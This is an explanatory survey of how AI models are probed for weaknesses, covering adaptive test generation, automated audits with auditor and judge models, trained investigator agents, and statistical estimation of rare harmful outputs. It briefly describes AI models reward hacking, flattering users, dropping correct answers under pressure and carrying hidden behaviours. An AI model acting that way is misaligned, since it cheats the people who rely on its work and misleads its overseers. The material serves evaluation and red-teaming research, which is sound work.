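Extra rounds don't help ProEval estimate an average, because it can choose the probes for that in advance. Searches for failures often do better as they adapt, and in PROBELLM, failure rates mostly rose with depth in the search tree. The number of rounds to budget for depends on how much of that benefit comes in the first few.

### Finding one faulty skill among sixteen

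Suppose a model has 16 skills, exactly one of which is faulty. A single test can combine several skills, and it fails whenever it includes the faulty one. Mathematicians call the problem of finding the faulty skill *group testing*. It dates to 1943, when the economist Robert Dorfman proposed mixing soldiers' blood samples so that one laboratory test could rule out syphilis in a whole group.

To find one faulty skill among sixteen, an adaptive evaluator first tests eight of them together. If the test fails, the fault is among those eight, and if it passes, the fault is among the other eight. Halving the remaining skills three more times leaves one, so the search takes four tests and four rounds.

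Four tests are also enough in a single round. The evaluator numbers the skills from 0 to 15 and writes each number as four binary digits. The first test combines all the skills whose first digit is 1, and the other three tests do the same for the second, third and fourth digits. Skill 11 is 1011, so if it is faulty, the model passes the second test and fails the other three. Writing 1 for each failure and 0 for each pass gives the number of the faulty skill, so adaptation doesn't reduce the number of tests here.

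This code stops working if there are two faults. If skills 5 (0101) and 10 (1010) are both faulty, all four tests fail, but skills 6 and 9 would produce the same result. There are 120 possible pairs, and six pass-or-fail tests have only 64 possible outcomes, so every method needs at least seven tests in the worst case. Three plans show what extra rounds save:

- *One test at a time.* Halving finds one faulty skill in four tests, and four more tests find the other.
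- *Two rounds.* The evaluator arranges the skills in a four-by-four grid and tests each row and each column. If two rows and two columns fail, they cross at four skills, and the faults lie at opposite corners. One more test on any corner settles which.
- *One round.* The evaluator tests the rows, the columns and the four diagonals, which wrap around the edges of the grid. Each skill is then in three tests, and two skills never share more than one test. Two faults can therefore spoil at most two of a healthy skill's tests, so the faulty skills are the ones that fail all three.

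If each test costs $2 and takes an hour, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Tests | Rounds | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at a time | 8 | 8 | $16 | 8 hours |
| Two rounds | 9 | 2 | $18 | 2 hours |
| One round | 12 | 1 | $24 | 1 hour |
| Each skill separately | 16 | 1 | $32 | 1 hour |

The second round saves three of the four tests that full adaptation would save. The gap between one round and many widens with more faults, because the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of faults in a one-round design guaranteed to find them all, but roughly in proportion to the number of faults in an adaptive search. Even then, two well-designed rounds can come within a constant factor of the number of tests an adaptive search needs.

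### Where language models depart from the theory

Group testing assumes that a faulty skill fails every time. If skill 11 showed its fault on only half of its attempts, the evaluator would have a one-in-eight chance of seeing all three failures that identify it. Running each of the four tests five times would raise that chance to 91%, but would take 20 probes.

It also assumes that if a model handles skills well separately, it will handle them well together. Wan and Wang's photograph experiment contradicts this, since many questions were still answered correctly after each change alone but not after two changes together. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) similarly noticed in *AutoDetect* that models that translated well into one language did worse when asked for several at once. When a model fails a combination, it may therefore still be able to handle each part separately.

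The theory also requires a complete list of skills, few of them faulty. Nobody has a complete list for a language model, and if a quarter of the skills are faulty, nearly every large group of them will fail.

The theory treats each test result as a yes or no, like that of a blood test. A written answer often also shows which step went wrong, so a person or model who reads the answers can learn more from each probe than the theory allows.

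### Letting a model form the hypotheses

In *model-led investigation*, the generator reads the results so far, states a hypothesis about a weakness and writes tests for it. After the travel model fails the hotel question, for example, the generator might hypothesize that the model has trouble with leap years, February dates or counting nights in general. It could then write questions about the same dates in 2027, a stay in April, and the number of days in 2028. One round of these three questions would largely separate the explanations.

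The methods differ mainly in how much feedback the generator receives. In *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 proposed five topics and wrote 50 questions on each with the help of reference material. It received only the target model's accuracy on each topic before proposing five more. Eight rounds produced up to 2,000 questions for about $15. The program then selected the topic that best combined difficulty with other aims, such as ranking models in an unexpected order.

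In another version, GPT-4 never saw the accuracies. The table shows the error rate of the best-scoring model on the resulting questions.

| Subject | Existing human-written tests | AutoBencher without feedback | AutoBencher with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10.3% | 25.7% | 44.0% |
| Economics | 5.6% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| Science | 40.0% | 14.4% | 47.5% |

Feedback made the questions harder in all three subjects. In science, the version without feedback wrote much easier questions than those in the human-written tests, although according to the paper's text it beat those tests on every measure. The paper compares eight rounds of feedback with none, so three rounds might have done nearly as well.

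AutoDetect searches further within each topic. One model divides a task such as coding into narrow points of knowledge. A second writes five questions on each point, then ten more one at a time, each based on the earlier questions and scores. A third reads the worst answers and suggests new points to test. Different points can be tested in parallel, so each set of points takes about 11 sequential rounds.

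The published figures make it possible to estimate what the ten adaptive steps added. For Llama 2 7B, Cheng and colleagues report one failure rate for all the questions and another for the adaptive steps alone. If the first figure includes the five starting questions, their failure rate follows by subtraction:

| Task | Starting questions (calculated) | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 16% | 57% |
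| Mathematics | 74% | 96% |
| Coding | 40% | 92% |

Adaptation more than tripled the failure rate on instructions but had little room to raise it in mathematics, where the model was already failing most questions. These rates also depend on the accuracy of the reference answers. Three people checked 150 items and judged 87% of the reference answers correct.

Tests from many rounds of adaptation can have a high failure rate and still be of little use for improving a model. Cheng and colleagues compared AutoDetect with OPRO, a method that shows a model its earlier scored attempts and asks for a better one. On instructions, OPRO reached a failure rate of 73%, compared with 57% for AutoDetect, but it kept returning to the same weaknesses. When the researchers retrained Llama 2 7B on each method's failures, its score on a separate test of following instructions rose from 32.3% to 34.8% with OPRO's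 failures and to 42.5% with AutoDetect's.

### Reading the target model's reasoning

*Task elicitation* gives the generator far more input. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ordinary benchmark and shows the generator questions the target model got right and others it got wrong, together with the target's written reasoning. The generator names a possible failure mode and writes a question to test it. The program filters the questions for difficulty, correctness and variety, then groups the ones the target fails and gives each group a short description.

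The number of rounds depends on how quickly the generator finds enough inconsistent answers. In the forecasting experiment, the target model gave probabilities for related events. If it puts the chance of one event at 50%, and the chance of a second at 60% given the first, it should put the chance of both at 30%. The generator started from the ten least consistent answers out of 100. It then proposed new topics, received the results, and repeated this until it had 30 questions whose answers were inconsistent enough. A final step, which took little compute, produced 30 similar questions.

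Reading the reasoning made legal questions harder for the target model, but it didn't consistently help with questions about politeness or common misconceptions. A run takes in about a million tokens for 50 successful questions, or 20,000 each, while an AutoBencher run uses about 750,000 tokens in total, or under 400 for each question it writes.

Brown and colleagues report hundreds of descriptions of weaknesses, but some give little information about what causes the weakness. One description for legal reasoning is that the question "uses passive voice for neutrality", which is true of most contracts. A sample question in the paper also seems to have a wrong answer key. According to the key, a merger agreement requires its statements to be accurate without exception, but the quoted clause makes an exception for errors with no serious effect on the company. A target model that read the clause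 correctly would count as failing.

Instead of starting from a benchmark, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had GPT-4o propose small families of tasks with code to score them. In each cycle, GPT-4o received a sample of earlier tasks, wrote a new family, checked how the target model did and revised the family up to five times. A filter then kept the family only if GPT-4o judged it interestingly new compared with its five nearest neighbours.

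With GPT-4o as both generator and target, 5,000 cycles cost $450 and produced 1,330 new families, or about 34 cents per family. People judged 92% of the tasks valid, and the automatic scores mostly agreed with the human ones. One of the failures the paper highlights is doubtful. The instructions were to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o left "Dog" in place, which is correct if the replacement is case-sensitive, because the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog".

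### When new weaknesses stop appearing

The most detailed record of what each round added comes from tests of a much smaller target model. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) tested a 460-million-parameter model that answers questions about images and is small enough to run on a phone. In each round, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote up to four questions on each of 21 images, marked the answers and rewrote a catalogue of weaknesses, which the researchers had started with 13 entries of their own.

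The search ran for 300 rounds and 18,148 probes, and added 24 weaknesses to the catalogue. Hashmi and colleagues describe the discoveries as sharply front-loaded, with half made by round 41 and all by round 51. Their list of discoveries, grouped by round, gives a less tidy picture:

| Rounds | Approximate probes | New weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 1,150 | 10 |
| 20–40 | 1,270 | 0 |
| 41–51 | 670 | 14 |
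| 52–300 | 15,060 | 0 |

About five-sixths of the probes came after the last discovery. But an evaluator who planned to stop after 20 rounds without a new weakness would have stopped around round 39 and missed 14 of the 24 weaknesses.

The search found broader weaknesses first. Seven of the weaknesses each added a category missing from the researchers' own list, such as miscounting objects or inventing details, and six of these categories had appeared by round 16. Most later discoveries were narrower cases of a known problem, such as trouble reading stacked charts or axis labels. A developer who would fix all chart reading together would get most of the benefit from the first 16 rounds, which took roughly a thousand probes.

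The catalogue gained four entries in round 51 and none in the next 249 rounds. Such an abrupt stop seems unlikely if the model's weaknesses were simply running out. The generator was told to attack weaknesses already in the catalogue and had to file every failure under one of 19 fixed labels, both of which would discourage new entries. The later rounds were still of some use, since they refined the descriptions until round 229. These results come from a single run.

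Lu and colleagues found no such limit. About 20% of proposals still passed their novelty filter after 5,000 cycles, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. But they were counting new tasks, including ones GPT-4o solved, and the number of possible tasks is practically unlimited. In task elicitation, a combined score for difficulty and variety rose steadily up to 160 questions, but that run is too short to show much about saturation. Whether a search appears to run out of new results depends heavily on how finely the evaluator distinguishes one result from another.

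Changing the generator may add more than extra rounds do. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the generator, 5,000 cycles produced 2,873 new task families, more than twice as many as with GPT-4o, and cost about 50% more. GPT-4o still judged what was new, and may have overrated the novelty of some tasks because another model's style was unfamiliar. In the forecasting experiment by Brown and colleagues, GPT-4o's average inconsistency was 0.62 on questions by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 on questions by Llama 3.1 70B. An evaluator whose search has stopped finding anything could reasonably try a different generator for a few rounds before giving up.

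### Turns and seeds in automated audits

Some weaknesses show up only over a long interaction, so testing for them requires a conversation. Anthropic's tool Petri gives an *auditor* model a short instruction, called a seed, that describes what to look for. The auditor invents a situation, plays the user and any software tools, and reacts to each reply from the target model. A judge then reads the whole transcript. Bloom, another Anthropic tool, has a model write many scenarios for one chosen behaviour and measures how often the behaviour appears.

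These tools can use more turns per audit, which lets the auditor follow up on earlier results, or more seeds or scenarios, which cover more situations. Twenty audits of 60 turns and 60 audits of 20 turns both use 1,200 turns, but if all the audits run in parallel, the first plan takes about three times as long because the turns within an audit must run in sequence.

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better preparation could replace some of those turns, using Petri on coding tasks. The study paired each of two auditor models with each of two target models and ran 20 audits of 60 turns per condition. Some auditors received a real codebase to draw on. Others could read transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark, sorted by whether it had shown the behaviour. A panel of three judge models scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

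Neither the codebase nor the transcripts had a consistent effect on two of the three behaviours, giving in to a user's bad suggestion and following harmful instructions. Their effects were more consistent on the third, *reward hacking*, where a model cheats on a task it can't complete honestly. The codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, while the other two pairings had scores near the minimum with or without it. The transcripts raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

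In a follow-up experiment, Slater and colleagues produced most of this increase by giving the auditors only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, with no transcripts, which suggests that reading past results was not the main cause. The auditors had probably learned how to set up a good test of cheating, and rather little about how the particular target behaves. The increase also disappeared when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently.

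The codebase result shows that a low score can come from a set-up that hides the behaviour. Other researchers had recommended real codebases because they make audits more realistic, but an evaluator who followed that advice could have wrongly concluded that the target rarely cheats. A pilot with a few audits per set-up takes few resources compared with a full run in a set-up that hides the behaviour.

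### Larger batches

An evaluator can shorten the wait by learning more in each round. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, gives its investigating agent tools that work in batches. The agent suggests what to explore, a second model writes a varied set of prompts, and the target answers them all before the agent's next turn. One set of tools offers the agent either 50 short summaries or the full transcripts, so it can skim the summaries and read the transcripts only where something looks odd.

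The methods described so far range from one question per round to hundreds:

| Method | Rounds | Size of a round |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher | 8 | up to 250 questions |
| AutoDetect | 11 per point of knowledge | 5 questions, then 1 at a time |
| VisionPsy-Nano's search | 300 | about 60 questions |
| Automated Capability Discovery | 5,000 | one family of two tasks |

A large batch wastes probes if they all follow the same wrong idea, and dividing it among several hypotheses limits that waste. For example, a batch of 60 questions could include ten for each of five hypotheses and ten for topics that nobody has tried. *Identifying the Achilles’ Heel* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler schedule. The first round tests random facts, and later rounds target facts that the target model often gets wrong. This method caused errors on up to 55% of questions across nine models.

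### Starting from an earlier model's failures

Failures found on one model can replace the first rounds of probing on the next. Lu and colleagues ran all 1,330 of GPT-4o's task families unchanged on Llama 3 8B. The questions were already written, so they could all run in one round. Llama did worse than GPT-4o almost everywhere, and worst on tasks with many steps.

Reusing tests works best when they were written for a stronger model than the one being tested. Brown and colleagues found that questions written to defeat a strong model were usually hard for weaker models too. But developers usually need to test a new model that is better than the last. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly old tests lose their value. One test set from February 2024 checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it. Models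 released within a year scored almost perfectly on it, yet an adaptive search using different wording still found the same kind of failure in them.

AutoDetect provides further evidence that failures are partly specific to a model. Llama 2 7B improved more when retrained on its own failures than on GPT-3.5's failures.

A safer approach is to carry over the hypothesis and write fresh questions for it. The VisionPsy-Nano search started with 13 suspected weaknesses, drawn partly from comparing the target with other small models. The search rewrote all 13 descriptions based on the results and effectively dropped one, on geometry, without testing it. Hashmi and colleagues argue that the list kept them from spending the first rounds rediscovering what they already knew, though they didn't run the search without it.

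### Training an investigator in advance

An evaluator can also do the adaptation once, by training the generator. In their study of conversations, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a generator against the target model, rewarding the generator whenever its messages produced the chosen behaviour. After a few thousand queries to the target, the generator's average success rates on three behaviours were 45%, 19% and 77%. Static tests from existing benchmarks found few failures or none. Training takes many rounds, but the trained generator can then write all its tests in a single batch.

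Let $T$ be the number of probes used in training, $s_0$ the success rate without training and $s_1$ the rate after it. Each failure costs $1/s_0$ probes without training and $1/s_1$ with it, so training pays for itself after

$$F = \frac{T}{1/s_0 - 1/s_1}$$

failures. If 3,000 training probes raise the rate from 5% to 45%, a failure costs 2.2 probes instead of 20, and the break-even point is 169 failures. If the untrained generator already succeeds 20% of the time, it is 1,080. A developer who wants examples for retraining may need that many. One who wants to know whether the behaviour exists needs only a few, and would do better to skip the training.

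Adaptation is easier to justify when one training run covers many behaviours. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigator models to write prompts that bring out a described behaviour. The training covers randomly chosen behaviours, so the investigator doesn't need a new search for each one. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on one strategy, as it did with the Gopher generator, so the training also includes a step that pushes the investigator towards new ones. The investigators' prompts drew out invented facts in 85% of attempts. If the $T$ probes of training cover 100 behaviours, each behaviour has to make up for only $T/100$ of them.

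Reusing an investigator on other target models is less certain. In the experiment by Zymet and colleagues, random pairs would have needed about 14,400 trials on Llama 3 70B to match 5,000 trials there by the search network trained on Mistral 7B. The training was therefore worthwhile if it cost less than 9,400 probes of the larger model, even without counting the weaknesses it found in Mistral. This suggests that a developer who releases a new version every few months should train the investigator on the current version while there is time, then run it on the next one in a single large batch. The remaining rounds can then test hypotheses about what has changed.

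## How can failures that occur once in thousands of answers be found?

In most of the searches described so far, the target model answers each prompt only once. But language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may answer the same prompt correctly 9,999 times and fail once. An evaluator who asks once will almost certainly record a pass. A service that answers such prompts a million times a day would produce the failure about a hundred times.

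### One answer per prompt hides failures

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures testers miss when they check only one answer per request. They gave five open models 313 plainly worded requests that a model should refuse. First they had each model always choose the most probable next word, which gives one fixed answer per request. Then they collected 10,000 randomly sampled answers to every request. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

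| Target model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request can also change which model looks safer. With few answers, Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but beyond 1,000 answers it failed on more.

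Asking again and again is expensive. If a prompt has a failure rate of $\mu$, the standard error of the rate measured from $n$ answers, as a fraction of $\mu$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}}.$$

Estimating a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures. If the model fails once in 10,000 answers, that requires about a million answers, while a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 30,000. At about three hundredths of a cent per short call, a million answers cost around $320 for one prompt and $100,000 for 313 prompts, not including the cost of judging them. At a failure rate of one in a billion, a single prompt would need 100 billion answers, which would cost about $32 million.

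### Sampling from a model that fails more often

*Importance sampling* needs fewer answers because it draws them from a *proposal model*, which here is a modified copy of the target model that fails more often. It then corrects for the difference between the two models.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the target gives answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the proposal gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The target's failure rate is then

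$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The second sum is an average over the proposal's answers, in which each failure counts as $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. With $n$ answers from the proposal, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,h(x_i).$$

For example, if the proposal gives a certain wrong answer 500 times as often as the target does, each appearance counts as 1/500. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the target can. (Active testing makes the same kind of correction when it chooses questions unevenly.)

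The method also produces examples of failures. Their weights help to sort them, because the target would hardly ever produce a failure with a far smaller weight than the others.

Suppose the target's failure rate is 0.001 and the proposal fails half the time. If all failures have the same weight, it must be $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The variance contributed by each answer is

$$0.001 \times 0.999 = 0.000999 \quad\text{when sampling from the target},$$

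$$0.5 \times 0.002^2 - 0.001^2 = 0.000001 \quad\text{when sampling from the proposal}.$$

The variance is about a thousand times smaller, so a standard error of 10% would take 100 answers from the proposal instead of 99,900 from the target.

### Why uneven weights shrink the gain

This ideal case requires the proposal to raise the probability of every failure by the same factor. Suppose the travel model gives two wrong answers about the leap-year stay, "two nights" and "four nights", each with a probability of 0.0005. The proposal gives "two nights" 49.9% of the time and "four nights" 0.1% of the time. It still fails half the time, but the weights are now 0.001 for "two nights" and 0.5 for "four nights". The variance per answer is 0.00025, so the gain is fourfold rather than thousandfold.

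The estimate can also be misleading. In 100 answers from this proposal, there is a 90% chance that "four nights" never appears. The estimate is then about 0.0005, half the true rate, and the results give no sign that a failure is missing. If "four nights" appears once, it raises the estimate by 0.005, to more than five times the true rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

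$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right].$$

The proposal's failure rate is $r$, and $D$ measures how much its mix of failures differs from the target's. If failure $j$ makes up a share $a_j$ of the target's failures and $b_j$ of the proposal's, then $D = \sum_j a_j^2/b_j - 1$. In the ideal case $D$ is zero and the bracket equals 1. With the two wrong answers, $D$ is about 124 and the bracket is about 250.

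Long answers make it harder to keep the weights even, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio for each token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 100 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 130.

### Ten to twenty times fewer answers

Angell and colleagues presented their version of the method at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. For each of the five target models, they used a tenth of the requests to choose the modified copy expected to give the steadiest estimates. They then drew 1,000 answers per request from that copy and compared the resulting estimates with the rates among 10,000 answers from the target.

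Most of the estimates agreed, and Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers across their experiments, not counting those used to choose the copy. The gain fell short of the ideal thousandfold, probably in part because the weights were uneven and in part because failures weren't very rare on some requests.

The method also worked on ordinary prompts. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 20 leading questions that might draw flattery and 20 that might draw invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was the rarer failure.

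The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures, because the reference figures come from only 10,000 answers. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the reference contains about ten failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. At 1 in 10,000, it contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison leaves out requests with no failures in the reference. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is far too rare to check with 10,000 answers.

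A failure rate can also depend heavily on the wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, and the estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. On Qwen2.5 7B, one request had an estimated rate of 0.0002, while its worst rewording had a rate of 0.45. An evaluator who only wants to find a failure may therefore do better to sample a few answers to each of many wordings than thousands of answers to one.

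The main practical limit is that the evaluator needs the target model's weights to make the modified copy, and both models' probabilities to compute the correction. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read the replies can't use the method in this form.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the first systematic work on very rare outputs, studied randomness in the prompt instead of the answer. The target models always chose their most probable next token, so the same input always produced the same output. The inputs came from eight artificial sources, such as random pieces of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make the model output a particular token.

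Wu and Hilton chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method then had only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to be of use. They compared two approaches:

- *Importance sampling* draws more of the inputs that favour the token, then reweights the results.
- *Activation extrapolation* records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

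Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, many of the methods' estimates were zero, which the scoring rule couldn't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which an evaluator working on a real problem doesn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a scoring rule that allows estimates of zero, and got a different result. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. The pairing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all in the rarest cases.

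Their own estimator, published in July, uses *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. The program draws a population of internal states like those that ordinary inputs produce.
2. It scores each state by how close the chosen token is to becoming the model's first choice.
3. It discards the lower-scoring states, copies the survivors and varies the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a score below the cut-off.
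4. It repeats this until the token becomes the first choice, then multiplies together the shares that survived each round.

If half the states survive each time, 30 rounds reach a rate of $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion.

On average, this estimator came closer to the true rates than the pairing method did, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu found that the pairing method is the better choice when underestimating a risk is much worse than overestimating it, because its errors are mostly overestimates.

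Both studies used models with only one to four layers. The splitting method also relies on a simplified statistical description of the model's internal states, and some of the states it reaches may not correspond to any real text. The true rates are also uncertain, because at a rate of one in a billion, even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four cases, which gives a standard error of roughly 48% of the rate.

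### A method that needs only the outputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from statistical physics that needs only the target model's outputs. Published in February, it requires a score that rises as an output gets closer to the event of interest. Their main example was a formula for how difficult a text is to read, which they applied to a small model trained to write children's stories. The search works like this:

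1. The program takes a finished story and scores it.
2. It cuts the story at a random point and has the model write a new ending.
3. If the score $s'$ of the new version is at least as high as the old score $s$, the program keeps the new version. If it is lower, the program keeps it with probability $e^{b(s'-s)}$.
4. It repeats this many thousands of times, raising the bias $b$ in stages.

With $b = 0.5$, for example, a version that scores two points lower has a 37% chance of replacing the old one. A larger $b$ pushes the search towards more extreme stories. The program then combines the results from all the stages and corrects for the bias to estimate how often each score occurs in ordinary output.

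The search generated roughly 400 million tokens, about as many as 4.2 million ordinary stories, but measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than those stories could. Its estimates for the rarest scores were still rough. Doubling the length of the search changed some of them by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues conclude only that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

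The search also exposed a weakness in the score. Many of the "hardest" stories were nonsense in which the model repeated a syllable dozens of times. Evaluators who search with a score should therefore read some of the extreme outputs before treating them as examples of the intended failure.

### Training a copy to reach one in a billion

Yes-or-no failures, such as deleting a customer's data, don't come with a score, and if they almost never happen, it is hard to get examples to build a proposal from. The estimator that Yang and colleagues published in September trains a modified copy of the target using a separate, related signal, but still uses the original yes-or-no definition to decide what counts as a failure. A penalty during training keeps the copy from concentrating on one easy kind of failure.

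Yang and colleagues tested it on 319 events, most of them the appearance of a particular token in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such simple events because they could calculate the true rates precisely. The target model assigns a probability to the token at every step, so even outputs without the token help to estimate its rate.

For GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, 128 outputs from the trained copy were enough to estimate rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. On average across these events, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. Gains were generally smaller and errors larger on Gemma 2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters.

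Training the copy is worthwhile only for very rare events. For outputs of ten tokens, training took as much computing time as generating about 46,000 ordinary outputs. The table shows the saving, with training included, for events in which three tokens had to appear in a set order. The goal was for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value.

| True rate | Cost of plain sampling divided by cost of the method |
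|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 9,700 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 33,000 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 170,000 | 7.6 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 35 |

The method was about 60 times less efficient than plain sampling at the highest rate, but more than 800 times more efficient for single tokens with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million.

Yang and colleagues also ran the February method on five of their events, giving it 38% more computing time than their own method. The rates and estimates below are per million outputs.

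| True rate | Trained copy | Cut and rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 616 | 619 | 600 |
| 11.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.014 | 0.013 | 0 |

The two methods did about equally well on the more common events, but the cut-and-rewrite search never found the three rarest. Yang and colleagues chose that search's settings themselves and didn't tune them for each event, so a specialist might get better results with it.

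The studies differ enough in their goals that their errors aren't directly comparable, but an evaluator can narrow the choice by access and rarity:

| Study | Source of chance | Access needed | Rarest rates tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | Model's internals | One in a billion | Many zeros before adjustment |
| Dorman and colleagues | Outputs | Outputs only | About 1 in 100,000 before finding nothing | Roughly the right order of magnitude |
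| Angell and colleagues | Outputs | Weights and probabilities | About 1 in 10,000 | Mostly close to a noisy reference |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | Model's internals | One in a billion | Fairly accurate on average, with wide scatter |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | Weights and probabilities | One in a billion | Usually within a factor of 15 |

All five studies used small models and short outputs. None tested a model that reasons at length before answering or an agent that works through many steps, where the product of ratios would have many more factors.

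### From a few hundred prompts to millions

Even a good estimator covers only the prompts that the evaluator gives it, and users will write millions of others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test set the worst failure rates among a large number of future prompts. They applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models.

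Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts whose failure rate is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts has a higher rate is

$$P(\text{worst rate} > \tau) = 1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If one prompt in 1,000 fails more than 10% of the time, 100 new prompts have a 9.5% chance of including such a prompt, and 10,000 almost certainly include one. But a test set of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of containing none, so the evaluator can't measure $F(0.1)$ directly from the test results. Jones and colleagues used *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extrapolate from the highest failure rates they observed.

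The method needs a failure rate for every test prompt, even when that rate is very low. According to Angell and colleagues, the 2025 study used the probability of one hand-written failing answer as a stand-in for this rate instead of sampling repeatedly. This takes little computation but misses the other ways the model could fail.

Angell and colleagues put their own estimates into the forecast instead. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random and used 30% to make predictions, which were close to the results for the other 70%. But with 25 rewordings of each request, almost every request must have had versions in both parts, so the test is weak evidence that the predictions would hold for requests on new subjects. Any such forecast also depends on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts.

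### Which prompts deserve more answers?

An evaluator who can see only a model's replies can still choose more wisely which prompts to repeat. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They collected five answers per prompt, then 150 per prompt in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 answers | Qwen 2.5 7B, 150 answers | Gemma 3n E4B, 5 answers | Gemma 3n E4B, 150 answers |
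|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Qwen's rate of unsafe answers barely changed, while the number of failing prompts doubled. Five answers to each of thousands of prompts are plenty to estimate an average, but they give little information about any one prompt. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 10% chance of failing at least once in five answers and a 95% chance in 150.

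After the first run, 4,923 prompts looked safe on Qwen, but 790 of them failed in the second run. To predict which prompts would fail, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a small statistical model on the first five answers to each prompt. The model used the prompts' embeddings and simple features of the text, such as length. When it scored a prompt, its training data contained no other prompts from the same narrow category.

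It ranked the apparently safe prompts by risk, and the riskiest tenth contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures. Generating 150 answers to each of these 493 prompts would take about 74,000 answers and find 201 failing prompts, or one for every 370 answers. Testing a random tenth would find one for every 930 or so. On Gemma, the riskiest tenth contained 18.7% of the hidden failures.

Much of this gain doesn't require training anything. The researchers also ranked each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed. The top tenth of this ranking held about 24% of the hidden failures on Qwen and about 17% on Gemma. Embedding similarity was useful here, although it was a poor guide in some of the experiments described earlier. About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were still outside the top tenth, so a low score doesn't show that a prompt is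 safe.

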